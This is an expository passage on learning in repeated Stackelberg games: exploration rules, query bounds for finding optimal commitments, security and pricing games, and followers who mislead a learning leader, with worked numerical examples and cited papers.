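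An estimate can stop changing before it is accurate. In the three-action game, a leader who plays A3 against an exact best-responder sees the same response every time, so its estimate doesn't change. This rule would then turn exploration off just when the leader needs it. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every move is informative.

In the 300-run simulation described earlier, exploration helped only in the early rounds. By the time the two leaders performed about equally well, the weight was close to zero, so they were following almost the same rule.

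This comparison measures how far the leader's move is from the equilibrium move, not the total cost, so it doesn't show how much exploration reduced regret. The theory doesn't show this either. Chen and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, the leader's move converges to the equilibrium, but they leave open how well the algorithm performs after any finite number of rounds.

### Buying a better response

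A leader can also learn by offering the follower part of its own payoff. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh, 2025) studies games in which each outcome gives both players amounts of several goods, such as apples and bananas. The leader knows what each outcome contains but not how much the follower values each good, so it risks offering too little to sway the follower or more than it needs to. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) describes the same problem when the leader pays the follower in money.

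One of their test games has two goods. The follower gets (1, 1) from response F1 and (0.8, 0.2) from F2, whatever the leader does, so it plays F1 unless the leader pays it to switch. The leader's payoffs before any payment, converted to a single number, are as follows:

| Leader's action | Follower plays F1 | Follower plays F2 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| L2 | 0.10 | 1.56 |

Suppose the leader offers c units of the first good in return for F2, which lowers its own payoff by 0.4c. A follower who puts weight w on the first good and 1 − w on the second accepts if w is at least 0.8/(0.6 + c). The true w is 0.8, so c = 0.4 is enough, and the leader could earn 1.40 a round by playing L2 and making that offer. But the leader initially considers every w from 0 to 1 equally likely.

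The short-sighted leader compares expected payoffs in the current round. An offer of 0.7 with L2 succeeds with probability 0.385. The leader earns 1.28 if it succeeds and 0.10 if it fails, so the expected payoff is 0.55, while L1 without an offer earns a certain 1. The leader therefore avoids L2 and makes an offer of about 0.5 with L1, which has an expected payoff of 1.04.

The long-sighted rule assumes that the leader will repeat an accepted offer until the end and otherwise go back to the best arrangement it has found. With n rounds left, including the current one, an offer with acceptance probability p is worth

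p × n × (payoff if accepted) + (1 − p) × [payoff if refused + (n − 1) × best payoff so far].

Over 40 rounds, offering 0.7 with L2 is worth 43.8, compared with 40 for playing L1 without an offer. A refusal lowers the total payoff by 0.9 once, while an acceptance adds 0.28 to every round.

Srisawad and colleagues compared the rules on 10,000 randomly generated games with two goods and 1,000 with three. Only 30 to 40 per cent of these games offered any gain from payments. The long-sighted rule that fully calculated acceptance probabilities had the lowest regret, even in short games. One reason was that a leader using the short-sighted rule sometimes mispredicted the follower's normal response and kept paying for something the follower would have done anyway. The follower always accepted, so the leader never discovered the mistake.

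In the game above, however, the short-sighted rule had the lowest regret. Its first offer, made with L1, was accepted. Because the follower's payoffs are the same under L1 and L2, the same offer was then certain to be accepted with L2. The long-sighted rule started with L2, had a lower offer rejected in the third round, and soon stayed at an offer slightly higher than necessary.

L1 served here as a cautious probe for L2, much as A2 prepares for A1 in the three-action game. The long-sighted formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes no further exploration after the current offer. It includes payoffs from many future rounds, but only the information the leader will gain from the next response.

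The opposite failure occurred in another game, where the leader could offer 0.5 of each good, which any follower would accept, and earn 1.5 a round. The best offer earned 1.625, but the short-sighted leader kept making the safe one and learned nothing about the follower. Over 40 rounds, it earns 5 less than it would with the best offer.

Srisawad and colleagues prove that, in very long games, the long-sighted rule converges to the best offer if the leader knows how the follower would respond without payment. The proof for the version that calculates acceptance probabilities in full covers only games with two goods.

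### Comparing rules for exploration

Several general rules try to balance learning and payoff without solving the whole game. Thompson sampling draws one value of θ at random from the leader's belief and plays the move that would be best if that value were true. Information-directed sampling, introduced in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), chooses the probabilities of its moves to minimise

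(expected regret this round)² / (expected information about which move is best).

The table shows how these rules perform in the three-action game with a uniform belief and an exact best-responder. The bonuses are multiples of information gain.

| Rule | What it needs besides a belief | Expected regret, 5 rounds | Expected regret, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate payoff only | Nothing | 2.67 | 10.67 |
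| Fixed bonus, λ = 3 | A weight | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Shrinking bonus, λ = 3/t | A starting weight and a schedule | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Shrinking bonus, λ = 2/t | A starting weight and a schedule | 2.67 | 10.67 |
| Thompson sampling | Nothing | 3.65 | 3.73 |
| Information-directed sampling | The probability that each move is best | 3.62 | 5.40 |
| Exact solution | The number of rounds | 2.67 | 3.13 |

A shrinking bonus keeps the leader from exploring forever, but it can also shrink before exploration starts. The leader needs a weight above 2.62 to leave A3. If the weight starts at 2, it never reaches that threshold, and the leader learns nothing that could change its choice. A fixed bonus of 3 does well here because an exact response settles the question at once and leaves no more information to gain.

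Thompson sampling has no weight to tune. At the start, it plays A1 with probability 8/15 and A3 with probability 7/15, so the leader soon learns which is better. But it never plays A2, because A2 is not the best action for any value of α. It also ignores the size of possible losses. If the leader lost 13 instead of 5 when A1 failed, Thompson sampling would still try A1 with the same probability. Its expected regret in a long game would then be 7.47, compared with 4.20 for starting with A2.

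One method that Srisawad and colleagues tested works much like Thompson sampling, although they don't call it that. It draws a possible set of follower preferences at random and considers the smallest offer that such a follower would accept. In their random games, using the middle of the remaining range instead gave lower regret. With two goods, the middle value halves the range after each response, while a random value leaves two thirds of it on average. Random draws are therefore a slow way to search when the follower's answers are exact.

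*Bayesian Learning In Episodic Zero-sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives regret guarantees for a player who samples a whole game from its belief and plays an equilibrium of that game. The guarantees hold whatever learning algorithm the opponent uses, but only in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They therefore don't cover most driving interactions, because the follower usually shares the leader's interest in avoiding a crash.

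Information-directed sampling also needs no weight, because multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies all the ratios by 100 and leaves their order unchanged. It counts only information about which move is best, so in the two-action game the answer to A2 has no value once the leader knows that α is above 5/12. Information gain and expected reward gain both still gave that answer some value. The 2014 paper also considers a version that rewards information about θ itself, and warns that it can give up payoff to learn facts that are irrelevant to the decision.

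In the three-action game, the rule plays A1 with probability 0.20 and A3 otherwise. Mixing in the safe action lowers the ratio but here only delays the discovery, so the rule does worse than Thompson sampling over 20 rounds. A leader restricted to the single action with the lowest ratio would start with A2 and follow the best plan for a long game. Unlike Thompson sampling, the rule responds to larger losses. If the leader loses 13 when A1 fails, the rule no longer starts with A1 and instead plays A2 with probability 0.32.

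Pricing is one Stackelberg application. In *Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing Via Actor-Critic Information-Directed Pricing* (2022), the seller keeps a finite list of possible demand models, finds the best price under each, and estimates how much the next sale would reveal about which price is best. Harrison and colleagues' seller, stuck at a price of 1, would escape if it used the ratio above, because that price reveals nothing and still has positive expected regret, which makes its ratio infinite. A seller using this method can still set poor prices if no model on its list is close to the true demand.

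Another option is optimism, where the leader assumes that the follower will respond as favourably as the evidence allows. In the three-action game, an optimistic leader plays A1 first and has an expected regret of 3.27 over 20 rounds. *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (2020) applies optimistic confidence bounds to repeated Stackelberg games. The algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even with infinitely many possible follower types whose payoffs the leader doesn't know. But optimism is unsuitable when one failure could be catastrophic, because the leader will try a dangerous move as long as the evidence hasn't ruled out that it might work.

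Of the rules in the table, only the exact solution accounts for how many rounds remain. In a five-round game, every rule that explores does worse than playing A3 throughout.

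## How many tests does it take to find the best commitment?

A leader can also search for its best commitment without any prior belief about the follower. It commits to a mixed strategy, sees the follower's exact best response, and uses that response to choose the next strategy to test. Computer scientists call each test a query and judge a method by how many queries it may need.

Suppose a guard covers site 1 with probability p and site 2 otherwise. An attacker knows p but not where the guard is on a given night. It gains 3 from hitting site 1 unguarded, 1 from hitting site 2 unguarded, and nothing from hitting a guarded site. It expects to gain 3(1 − p) from site 1 and p from site 2, so it attacks site 1 when p is below 0.75. The guard's expected loss is 10(1 − p) from an attack on site 1 and p from an attack on site 2.

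The guard does best with p = 0.75. The attacker is then indifferent and, by the usual convention, picks site 2, so the guard loses 0.75. If p is 0.001 too high, the loss rises by 0.001. If p is 0.001 too low, the attacker switches to site 1 and the loss jumps to 2.51.

A guard who doesn't know the attacker's values can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. At p = 0.5 the attacker chooses site 1, so the boundary must be higher, and the guard next tries p = 0.75. After ten queries the interval is 1/1024 wide. The guard should play the upper end, where the payoff is at most about 0.001 below that of the best p, because at the lower end it could be 1.76 below.

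Halving can find the boundary exactly if the payoffs have limited precision. If the attacker's two values are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the boundary is a fraction with a denominator of at most 20. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/380 apart. Nine queries are enough because they narrow the interval to a width of 1/512, so it contains only one such fraction. With more precise payoffs, boundaries can lie closer together and the search takes longer. The general results therefore depend on L, the number of bits needed to write down a payoff.

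### Why the best commitment is at a corner

With three actions, the leader's mixed strategies form a triangle instead of a line. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, give this example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| Leader's action | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Centre | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
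| Top | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Middle | (4, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The follower plays Left if Top is the leader's most likely action, Centre if Middle is, and Right if Bottom is. This divides the triangle into three regions, one for each response. The regions meet where the leader's three actions each have probability 1/3.

The boundaries between regions are always flat. The follower's expected payoff from a response is an average weighted by the leader's probabilities, so the difference in expected payoff between two responses changes at a constant rate as the leader shifts probability from one action to another. The points where this difference is zero form a straight line in the triangle, or a flat surface if the leader has more than three actions.

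Within a region the follower's response is fixed, so the leader's payoff also changes at a constant rate in any direction. The leader can keep moving in a direction that improves its payoff until it reaches a side of the region, and then along that side to a corner. In the Left region, for example, the leader earns 4 times the probability of Middle, and the best corner is an even mixture of Top and Middle, which earns 2. The best corners of the Centre and Right regions earn 2/3 and 1, respectively. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) proves that every finite game has an optimal commitment at a corner of some region.

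When the leader mixes Top and Middle evenly, the follower is indifferent between Left and Centre, but the leader would get only 0.5 if the follower chose Centre. Bulinski and colleagues show that such drops in the leader's payoff are seldom tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the drop is no larger than Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W when W is large.

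If the leader knows every boundary, it can find the best corner by solving one linear program for each of the follower's responses. The learning problem is therefore to find the boundaries.

### Mapping the regions

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala published the first general method. They assume that the follower is myopic or that a new one arrives each round, which rules out deliberately false responses. The method works as follows:

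1. Query random strategies until every response with a reasonably large region has appeared.
2. Start with an outer estimate of each region that covers the whole strategy space.
3. If two outer estimates overlap, query a point in the overlap. The response must differ from at least one of the two that the estimates describe. Draw a line from this point to a known point with that other response, and halve it until it gives a point on a boundary.
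4. Find enough nearby points to fix the whole boundary, trim the estimates, and repeat until no two overlap.

If the leader has m actions and the follower has n, the number of queries is at most of order

F × n ln n + m × n² × L,

where 1/F is the smallest share of the strategy space that any relevant region occupies. The first term is the cost of the random search, and the second is the cost of locating up to about n² boundaries.

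F can be enormous. Suppose the attacker in the patrol game can also stay at home for a payoff of 0.7515. It does so only when p is between 0.7495 and 0.7515. The guard loses nothing in that range, so its best commitment is there, but a random query has only a 1 in 500 chance of landing in it. Letchford and colleagues leave out very small regions, suggesting that solutions in them may be too unstable to rely on.

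Halving would find this region in at most nine queries, because the attacker stays at home as soon as site 1 stops being its best choice. This works because the guard has only one probability to vary. When the leader has more actions, the lines it has searched can all miss a small region.

### Security games

A guard force has too many pure strategies for the method by Letchford and colleagues. If each of 20 guards can protect either of two sites, there are about a million ways to assign them. But an attacker cares only about how likely each site is to be covered. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) therefore search over these probabilities, one per site.

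Their algorithm finds the best coverage as if the attacker could choose only among sites it has already attacked, leaving the others almost unprotected. If the attacker then chooses a new site, the algorithm has found a new region. Otherwise, none of the sites not yet attacked can be the target at the best commitment, and the search can stop. Within each region, the algorithm uses an existing method that optimises over a convex shape by testing only whether given points are inside it.

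For n sites, the number of queries is at most of order

n^6.5 × (ln(n/(εδ)) + L),

leaving out some logarithmic factors. The result is within ε of the best commitment, except with probability δ. Each region must be empty or contain a ball of radius 1/2^L, but making the ball half as large adds only one to L, whereas halving the smallest region doubles F. Some minimum size is unavoidable. If the attacker chose the guards' preferred target only at one exact set of coverage probabilities, no search could be sure of finding it.

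Blum and colleagues recognise that testing an attacker's responses may be questionable against terrorists, but consider it reasonable in routine operations against smugglers. Computing the best commitment in these games can also be very slow, even when the guards know every payoff.

### Checking the corners

*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) removed F from the general bound. Its algorithm keeps an outer and an inner estimate of each region. The outer estimate contains every point the known boundaries allow, and the inner estimate contains the points known to produce that region's response and everything between them.

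The algorithm first separates the outer estimates with the boundary search by Letchford and colleagues, and then queries the corners of each one. If all the corners produce the same response, so does every strategy between them, and that region is complete. If a corner produces a response that hasn't appeared before, the algorithm has found a new region without relying on random search. The number of queries is at most of order

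m × n² × L + n × C(m + n, m),

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n, and limits how many corners one region can have. This limit is 286 if the leader has 3 actions and the follower has 10, but about 138 billion if each has 20.

In security games, one query can replace all the corner checks for a region. The guards cover the region's site as heavily as its outer estimate allows and leave unprotected every site the attacker has never chosen. If the attacker still prefers the region's site, it would not switch to an untried site anywhere in that region. This reduces the bound to order n³ × L. With ten sites, the power of n falls from about 3 million to 1,000.

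Bacchiocchi and colleagues found several problems with the general algorithm. It requires the follower to break ties in whatever way suits the search, and every non-empty region to have a minimum size. It also excludes games in which boundaries coincide or too many meet at one point. Even when a game meets all these conditions, the algorithm can fail by halving a line that lies entirely inside one region and so never crosses the target boundary.

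The query count also left out the precision of the leader's own strategies. If the algorithm can choose random strategies with unlimited decimal places, one of them may lie extremely close to a boundary. The search may then need a number of halvings that grows exponentially with L to separate that strategy from the boundary.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues limit the precision of the random strategies and accept a small probability ζ of failure. They also query a point just inside each corner instead of the corner itself. In the patrol game, a query at exactly 0.75 would show only how the attacker breaks ties. A point slightly to one side gives an unambiguous answer, and Bacchiocchi and colleagues calculate how close it must be for that answer to settle what happens at the corner. Their algorithm needs at most of order

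n² × (m⁷ × L × ln(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m))

queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. The power of m is much higher than in the earlier bound, but the guarantee no longer requires any of the four assumptions.

### When the leader has to search everywhere

The number of corners remains in the bound because some games require a search that long. Peng and colleagues prove this with a game in which half of the leader's m actions form a secret set. One of the follower's responses gives the leader a very large payoff, and every other response gives it a payoff of 1. The follower chooses the high-payoff response only if the leader spreads its probability almost evenly over the secret set and puts almost none elsewhere.

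The regions for different possible secret sets don't overlap, so each query can test only one set. A failed query rules out that set but gives no hint about which of the others is correct, because the response would be the same for all of them. There are 252 possible sets if the leader has 10 actions and 184,756 if it has 20, so the number of queries any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of actions.

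This is a worst case, and the difficulty comes partly from the leader's payoffs. If the hidden response gave the leader a payoff below 1, the leader could ignore it. The general algorithms by Letchford, Peng, Bacchiocchi and their colleagues would still search for its region, because they map all the regions before choosing a commitment.

The problem is also hard partly because the follower always chooses its best response, so it makes no mistakes that would reveal how strong its preferences are. Peng and colleagues cite a result by Haghtalab and others that a noisy attacker's preferences can be learned from its responses to only three sufficiently different strategies, if the defender repeats each one often enough.

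### Prices and purchases

A leader can learn more from each query if the follower responds with a quantity. *Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu, 2015) studies a seller who sets prices for d goods and sees how much of each a buyer purchases. Economists call this revealed-preference feedback, because the buyer's choices give evidence of how it values the goods.

In their one-good example, x units are worth √x to the buyer and cost the seller x to produce. At price p the buyer purchases 1/(4p²) units, which gives the seller a profit of

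1/(4p) − 1/(4p²).

This curve rises to a peak at p = 2 and then falls, but it bends the other way above p = 3. With many goods, a profit function that bends in both directions can be very hard to maximise by trial and error. But the seller can also write its profit in terms of the quantity sold, using the price 1/(2√x) at which the buyer purchases exactly x:

√x/2 − x.

This function is concave (it bends downwards everywhere), so a search that keeps improving the quantity will reach the best one, 1/16 of a unit.

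The seller controls the quantity only indirectly, by adjusting the price until the buyer purchases the target amount. At a price of 1, the buyer purchases 0.25 units, which is too much, so the seller raises the price. At a price of 2.5, the buyer purchases 0.04 units, which is too little, so the seller lowers it. With several goods, the seller raises the price of each good that is selling above its target and lowers the prices of the others. Once purchases are close to the target, the seller observes the profit and uses it to choose the next target.

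The number of queries is polynomial in the number of goods and in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. If the responses contain no noise, the dependence on 1/ε falls to a polynomial in log(1/ε). The seller does not need a formula for the buyer's valuation but must make strong assumptions about its shape. Each extra unit must be worth less to the buyer than the one before by at least some minimum amount, so a small price change can't cause a sudden jump in purchases. Scaling every quantity by the same factor must also multiply the total value by a predictable amount. Several standard valuation functions in economics meet these conditions. Roth and colleagues use a similar method, with somewhat different conditions, for a city that sets road tolls and watches how traffic responds.

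The leader may instead know the formula for the follower's response, except for some unknown numbers. Yang, Poovendran and Hespanha (2021), in *Adaptive learning in two-player Stackelberg games with application to network security*, prove that the leader's predicted cost then matches its actual cost to within a chosen error after a finite time. This guarantee covers only the actions the leader takes, so its estimates of the unknown numbers may still be wrong. To be sure of learning the correct numbers, the leader must vary its actions enough, a condition control engineers call persistent excitation.

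### A known list of followers

A list of possible followers can shorten the search even more. Suppose the guard knows that the attacker's boundary is at 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. A query at 0.7 shows whether the boundary is 0.6, and if it isn't, a query at 0.8 shows which of the other two it is. The guard finds the exact boundary in at most two queries.

When a different follower may arrive each round, the leader has to learn how common each type is. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, study a leader that knows the payoffs of K types but never finds out which type it faced. The leader can calculate what each commitment would earn against each type, so its expected payoff depends on only K unknown numbers, the proportions of the types. Their algorithm estimates these proportions from the leader's payoffs. It considers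 only commitments at or very near the corners of the regions in which each type's best response stays the same.

If the types arrive at random, regret over T rounds is at most of order K√T ln T, whereas the best earlier guarantee grew as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The algorithm may need a lot of computing time, because the number of corners can be exponential.

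The number of regions can stay small even with several followers. Suppose the leader has two actions and faces ten followers, each with two possible types and two responses. Each type of each follower switches response at most once as the leader varies the probability of its first action, so there are at most 20 switching points and 21 regions, even though there are about a million ways to assign a response to every type of every follower. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* proves more generally that the number of regions is polynomial in the number of followers if the number of leader actions is fixed.

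If the leader doesn't know the types' payoffs, finding the best commitment can become impractical. Suppose there are two equally common types. One plays X when p is below 0.501, the other plays X when p is above 0.5, and each plays Y otherwise. Both play X only when p is between 0.5 and 0.501. On either side of this gap, the leader sees X half the time and Y half the time. If it can't tell the types apart, it doesn't know which way to move, so it can't use halving to find the gap.

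*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* proves that in such games the leader's regret can reach the order of 2^(2L), even with only a few actions and types. For 32-bit payoffs (L = 32), that is about 18 billion billion. If the leader learns the follower's type after each round, it can locate each type's boundaries separately. For this case, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T. After each stage, the algorithm discards the commitments that look too far from the best.

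### When context predicts the follower

The leader may also have evidence about which follower is coming, such as camera footage that may help a wildlife park predict the kind of intruder. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2025) studies a leader who knows the possible types and has a set of candidate rules for predicting the type from the context. One of the rules is correct, and the leader learns the follower's type after each round.

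The leader doesn't always have to find the correct rule because, as with information sufficiency, only differences that affect its choice matter. In one example, no learner can guarantee a finite number of wrong predictions about the type, but the same commitment is optimal for the types that are hard to distinguish, so the leader can play optimally from the start.

When the types do call for different commitments, a mixed strategy can reduce the loss from not knowing the type. Suppose three types of poacher each target a different area, and each type comes in only one of three seasons. The rangers earn 1 for guarding the right area and 0 otherwise, but they don't know the order in which the types come. By the third season only one type is left, so they can lose only in the first two. If they predict one type each season and guard its area, they could be wrong both times and lose 2. If they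 instead divide their time evenly among the areas still possible, they lose 2/3 in the first season and 1/2 in the second, for a total of 7/6.

Balcan and colleagues define the Stackelberg–Littlestone dimension, which equals the lowest worst-case regret any deterministic learning algorithm can guarantee. It is 7/6 here, while the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the number of unavoidable wrong predictions, is 2. For ten types and ten contexts, the two dimensions are about 7.07 and 9.

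### What a query count leaves out

All the query bounds for exact best responses assume that the follower responds only to the current commitment. A follower that learns from experience may respond to the average of past commitments instead. If the guard has played p = 0.5 for 100 nights and then switches to p = 1, the average takes another 100 nights to reach 0.75, so what should be one query takes 100 rounds.

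*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli showing that this delay is severe in some games. In these games, finding the best commitment takes exponentially many rounds against learners that favour the action that would have done best on average so far, but only polynomially many against a different class of learners. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) explains that if the follower forgets the past quickly enough, the leader can treat its responses as approximate best responses and use a query-based algorithm.

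The counts also weight every query equally, although the payoff lost while learning can vary widely. In the patrol game, the guard loses about 28.2 in total over its ten halving queries, compared with 7.5 over ten nights at the best p, because most of the queries fall just below the boundary and draw an attack on site 1. If the guard instead started at p = 1 and lowered p by 1/32 each night, its tenth query would be the first to draw an attack on site 1. It would lose about 10.7 over the ten nights, but would locate the boundary only to within 1/32 instead of 1/1024.

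## What if the follower knows it is being tested?

Geary and colleagues assume a myopic follower, as do most designers of algorithms for repeated games. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* still makes this assumption in 2026. It is reasonable if the follower will never meet the leader again. But a follower who expects more rounds and knows that the leader is learning may do better by choosing an action that misleads the leader.

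Suppose the leader in the three-action game announces that it will play A1 first, repeat it as long as the follower yields by playing B1, and play A3 in every remaining round after the first refusal. There are n rounds after the first.

A follower with α = 0.5 values yielding to A1 at 1.5 and refusing at 1, so an honest one yields. If it always yields, it gets 1.5 in each of the n + 1 rounds. If it refuses in the first round, it gets 1 in that round and 2 from A3 in each of the n rounds that follow. The totals are equal at n = 1, and refusing is better from n = 2 onward.

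For any α, refusing at once is worth 7 − 12α + 2n and always yielding is worth 3α(n + 1). Refusing pays when

α < (2n + 7)/(3n + 15).

With n = 0, this is the honest switching point, 7/15. As n grows, it approaches 2/3, where the follower values yielding to A1 as much as A3. A follower below 2/3 gains nothing by yielding for a while and refusing later, because each extra round of yielding replaces a payoff of 2 with a smaller one.

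If the follower yields, the leader gains 1 in each of n + 1 rounds compared with playing A3 throughout. If the follower refuses, the leader loses 7 once. When a is the share of followers who refuse, the leader's expected gain from the test is (1 − a)(n + 1) − 7a, which is positive when a is below (n + 1)/(n + 8). With honest followers, a is 7/15, so the expected gain is positive when n is at least 6. With followers who look ahead, the condition becomes n² − 5n − 41 > 0, so n must be at least 10.

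| Rounds after the test (n) | Far-sighted followers refuse below α = | Leader's gain, honest followers | Leader's gain, far-sighted followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | −1.67 | −2.24 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −1.06 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 7.40 | 3.13 |
| 99 | 0.66 | 50.07 | 29.70 |

The calculation assumes that the plan is fixed and that the follower knows it, including the number of rounds. A stranger at a merge knows neither the plan nor the number of rounds, and the encounter is usually over before the stranger could gain from hiding. The details of the plan also matter. If the leader promised to keep playing A1 after a single B1, a wholly selfish follower could yield once for a payoff of 0 and then refuse for a payoff of 7 in every later round.

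### The cautious probe stops working

With honest followers, starting with A2 was slightly better than starting with A1, because A2 screened out the followers who would do the most damage. This advantage disappears when followers are far-sighted. Suppose the leader plays A2, settles on A3 if it sees B1, and otherwise tests A1 as before. A selfish follower who answers A2 honestly, with B1, gets 2, and then 2 more from A3. If it answers B2 instead, it gets only 1, but the leader then tries A1, which the follower refuses for a payoff of 7, so it gains 4 by lying. An honest follower with α = 0.4 would give the same two answers, so the leader never detects the lie.

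Every follower with α below 4/9 prefers to answer A2 with B2 and then refuse A1. Followers between 4/9 and roughly 2/3 answer B1 instead, to avoid being asked for more. In a 20-round game, starting with A2 now earns the leader 42.1 on average and starting with A1 earns 43.1, compared with 47.5 and 47.4 against honest followers. A1, the bolder test, is now the better start because a follower loses more by lying in response to it.

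### The ratchet effect

Economists call a closely related problem the ratchet effect. An agent who produces a lot this year reveals that production is easy, and the principal may set a higher target next year, so the agent holds back. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two-stage models by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole in 1985 and by Laffont and Tirole in 1988. The principal in these models cannot commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. It might gain by promising not to raise the target, but the agent has no reason to believe the promise.

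In the three-action game, the leader keeps its word, but followers still hide because those who yield get worse terms under the plan. The leader could change the terms by threatening to play A2 instead of A3 after a refusal. In a long game, every follower with α above 1/3 would then yield. But the leader would have to carry out the threat against the rest, earning −1 a round, and its average payoff would fall to 5/3, below the 2 it can get from A3 without learning anything.

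Pricing is the extreme case. Suppose a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96, each equally likely, and the seller makes an offer in every round. The best fixed price is 96, which brings in 32 a round on average. If the seller tries to earn more by starting at 96 and dropping to 35 after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 is better off refusing the first offer. That buyer gains nothing by paying 96, but gains 61 in every later round by paying 35.

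If a buyer has a fixed value and is as patient as the seller, no pricing policy earns more on average than the best fixed price, even if the seller can commit to the policy in advance. Albert and colleagues call this the No Learning Theorem.

The proof turns any policy into a single sale. The seller asks the buyer for its value, works out what a buyer with that value would purchase under the policy, picks one round at random, and carries out only that round's trade. The buyer has no reason to lie, because these purchases are the best ones for its true value. On average, the single sale earns the policy's average revenue per round, and Roger Myerson showed that no single sale can earn more on average than the best fixed price.

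### Posing as someone else

A follower who wants to mislead a learning leader must act consistently, and the simplest way is to behave throughout like another type that the leader thinks possible. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be either of two types, and the ranger's payoffs are the same for both.

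| Ranger patrols, poacher attacks | Ranger | Poacher A | Poacher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1, area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1, area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2, area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2, area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against A, the ranger should patrol area 1 with probability 3/4. A then expects 0 from either area and, by the usual tie-breaking convention, attacks area 1, so the ranger earns 1/2. Against B, the best probability is 1/2, and the ranger earns 0. If the ranger patrols area 1 with probability 0.6, an honest A attacks area 1 and an honest B attacks area 2, so one attack reveals which type the ranger faces.

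But A does better by behaving like B. The ranger then settles on even patrols, and A attacks area 1 for an expected payoff of 1 instead of 0. The ranger earns 0 against both types and cannot tell them apart.

The ranger can make imitating B less attractive by patrolling area 1 just over half the time whenever the poacher behaves like B, which makes a real B attack area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff against B only slightly, from 0 to −0.005. A poacher of type A who kept imitating B would also have to attack area 2, for a payoff of −1/3, so it prefers to be honest and get 0. The ranger's average payoff is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if nobody lied.

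This works only because the model makes a poacher who poses as another type keep acting as that type. If A could pose as B until the patrols settled and then attack area 1, it would still earn about 1 each time. The ranger would have to keep watching and, after the first attack on area 1, go back to patrolling it three quarters of the time.

Gan and colleagues also show that a leader that ignores deception can lose almost all the payoff it could have earned. In one game, the leader earns 0.5 if it allows for lying, but its payoff can be arbitrarily close to zero if it doesn't. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find or even closely approximate the best policy in every game with many types, but the problem is manageable for a small, fixed number of types.

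Deception by the follower can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and each is tempted to defect. If the follower convinces the leader that it enjoys cooperating, and behaves accordingly, the leader can safely commit to cooperation, and both get −1 instead of −2.

### When any lie is possible

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower pretend to have any payoffs, instead of limiting it to a list of types. They prove that the follower can then steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself however the follower responds.

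The proof relies on a threat. The follower picks the commitment it wants from the leader and the response it will give, and it answers every other commitment in whichever way is worst for the leader. The leader then can't do better than the chosen commitment, as long as that commitment gives it the maximin payoff. Birmpas and colleagues show that there is always an ordinary payoff table that leads to the same outcome, even though such threats might look too erratic to come from a real person's preferences. They also show that the follower can compute this table efficiently.

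In the three-action game, a selfish follower can get its best outcome by posing as an enemy, a follower whose payoffs are the leader's with the sign reversed. The leader's best commitment against an enemy is to play A1 with probability 3/11 and A3 otherwise, which guarantees the leader a payoff of 1/11. The follower responds with B2 and earns 37/11, or about 3.4 a round, instead of the 2 it would get by behaving honestly. The leader's payoff falls from 2 to 1/11, or about 0.09.

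A leader who knows the altruism formula is much harder to fool. The leader could commit to A1 with probability 0.1 and A3 with probability 0.9. Every follower with α between 0 and 1 answers that mixture with B2, while an enemy answers B1, so a single response would expose the lie. The follower could still lie about α, as in the hiding calculation, but it could no longer pretend to have preferences outside the formula, provided that the formula is right.

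### Waiting before using the answer

A lie costs the follower something now and pays off later. If the follower cares less about later rounds than the leader does, the leader can discourage lying by waiting before it acts on a response. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, build their method on this. Their follower counts each round for γ times the one before, perhaps because it may leave the game at any time. If the leader uses each response only after D rounds, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no lie can gain the follower more than

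γ^D / (1 − γ).

The follower will never give up more than this in a single round, so its responses are always close to its best ones.

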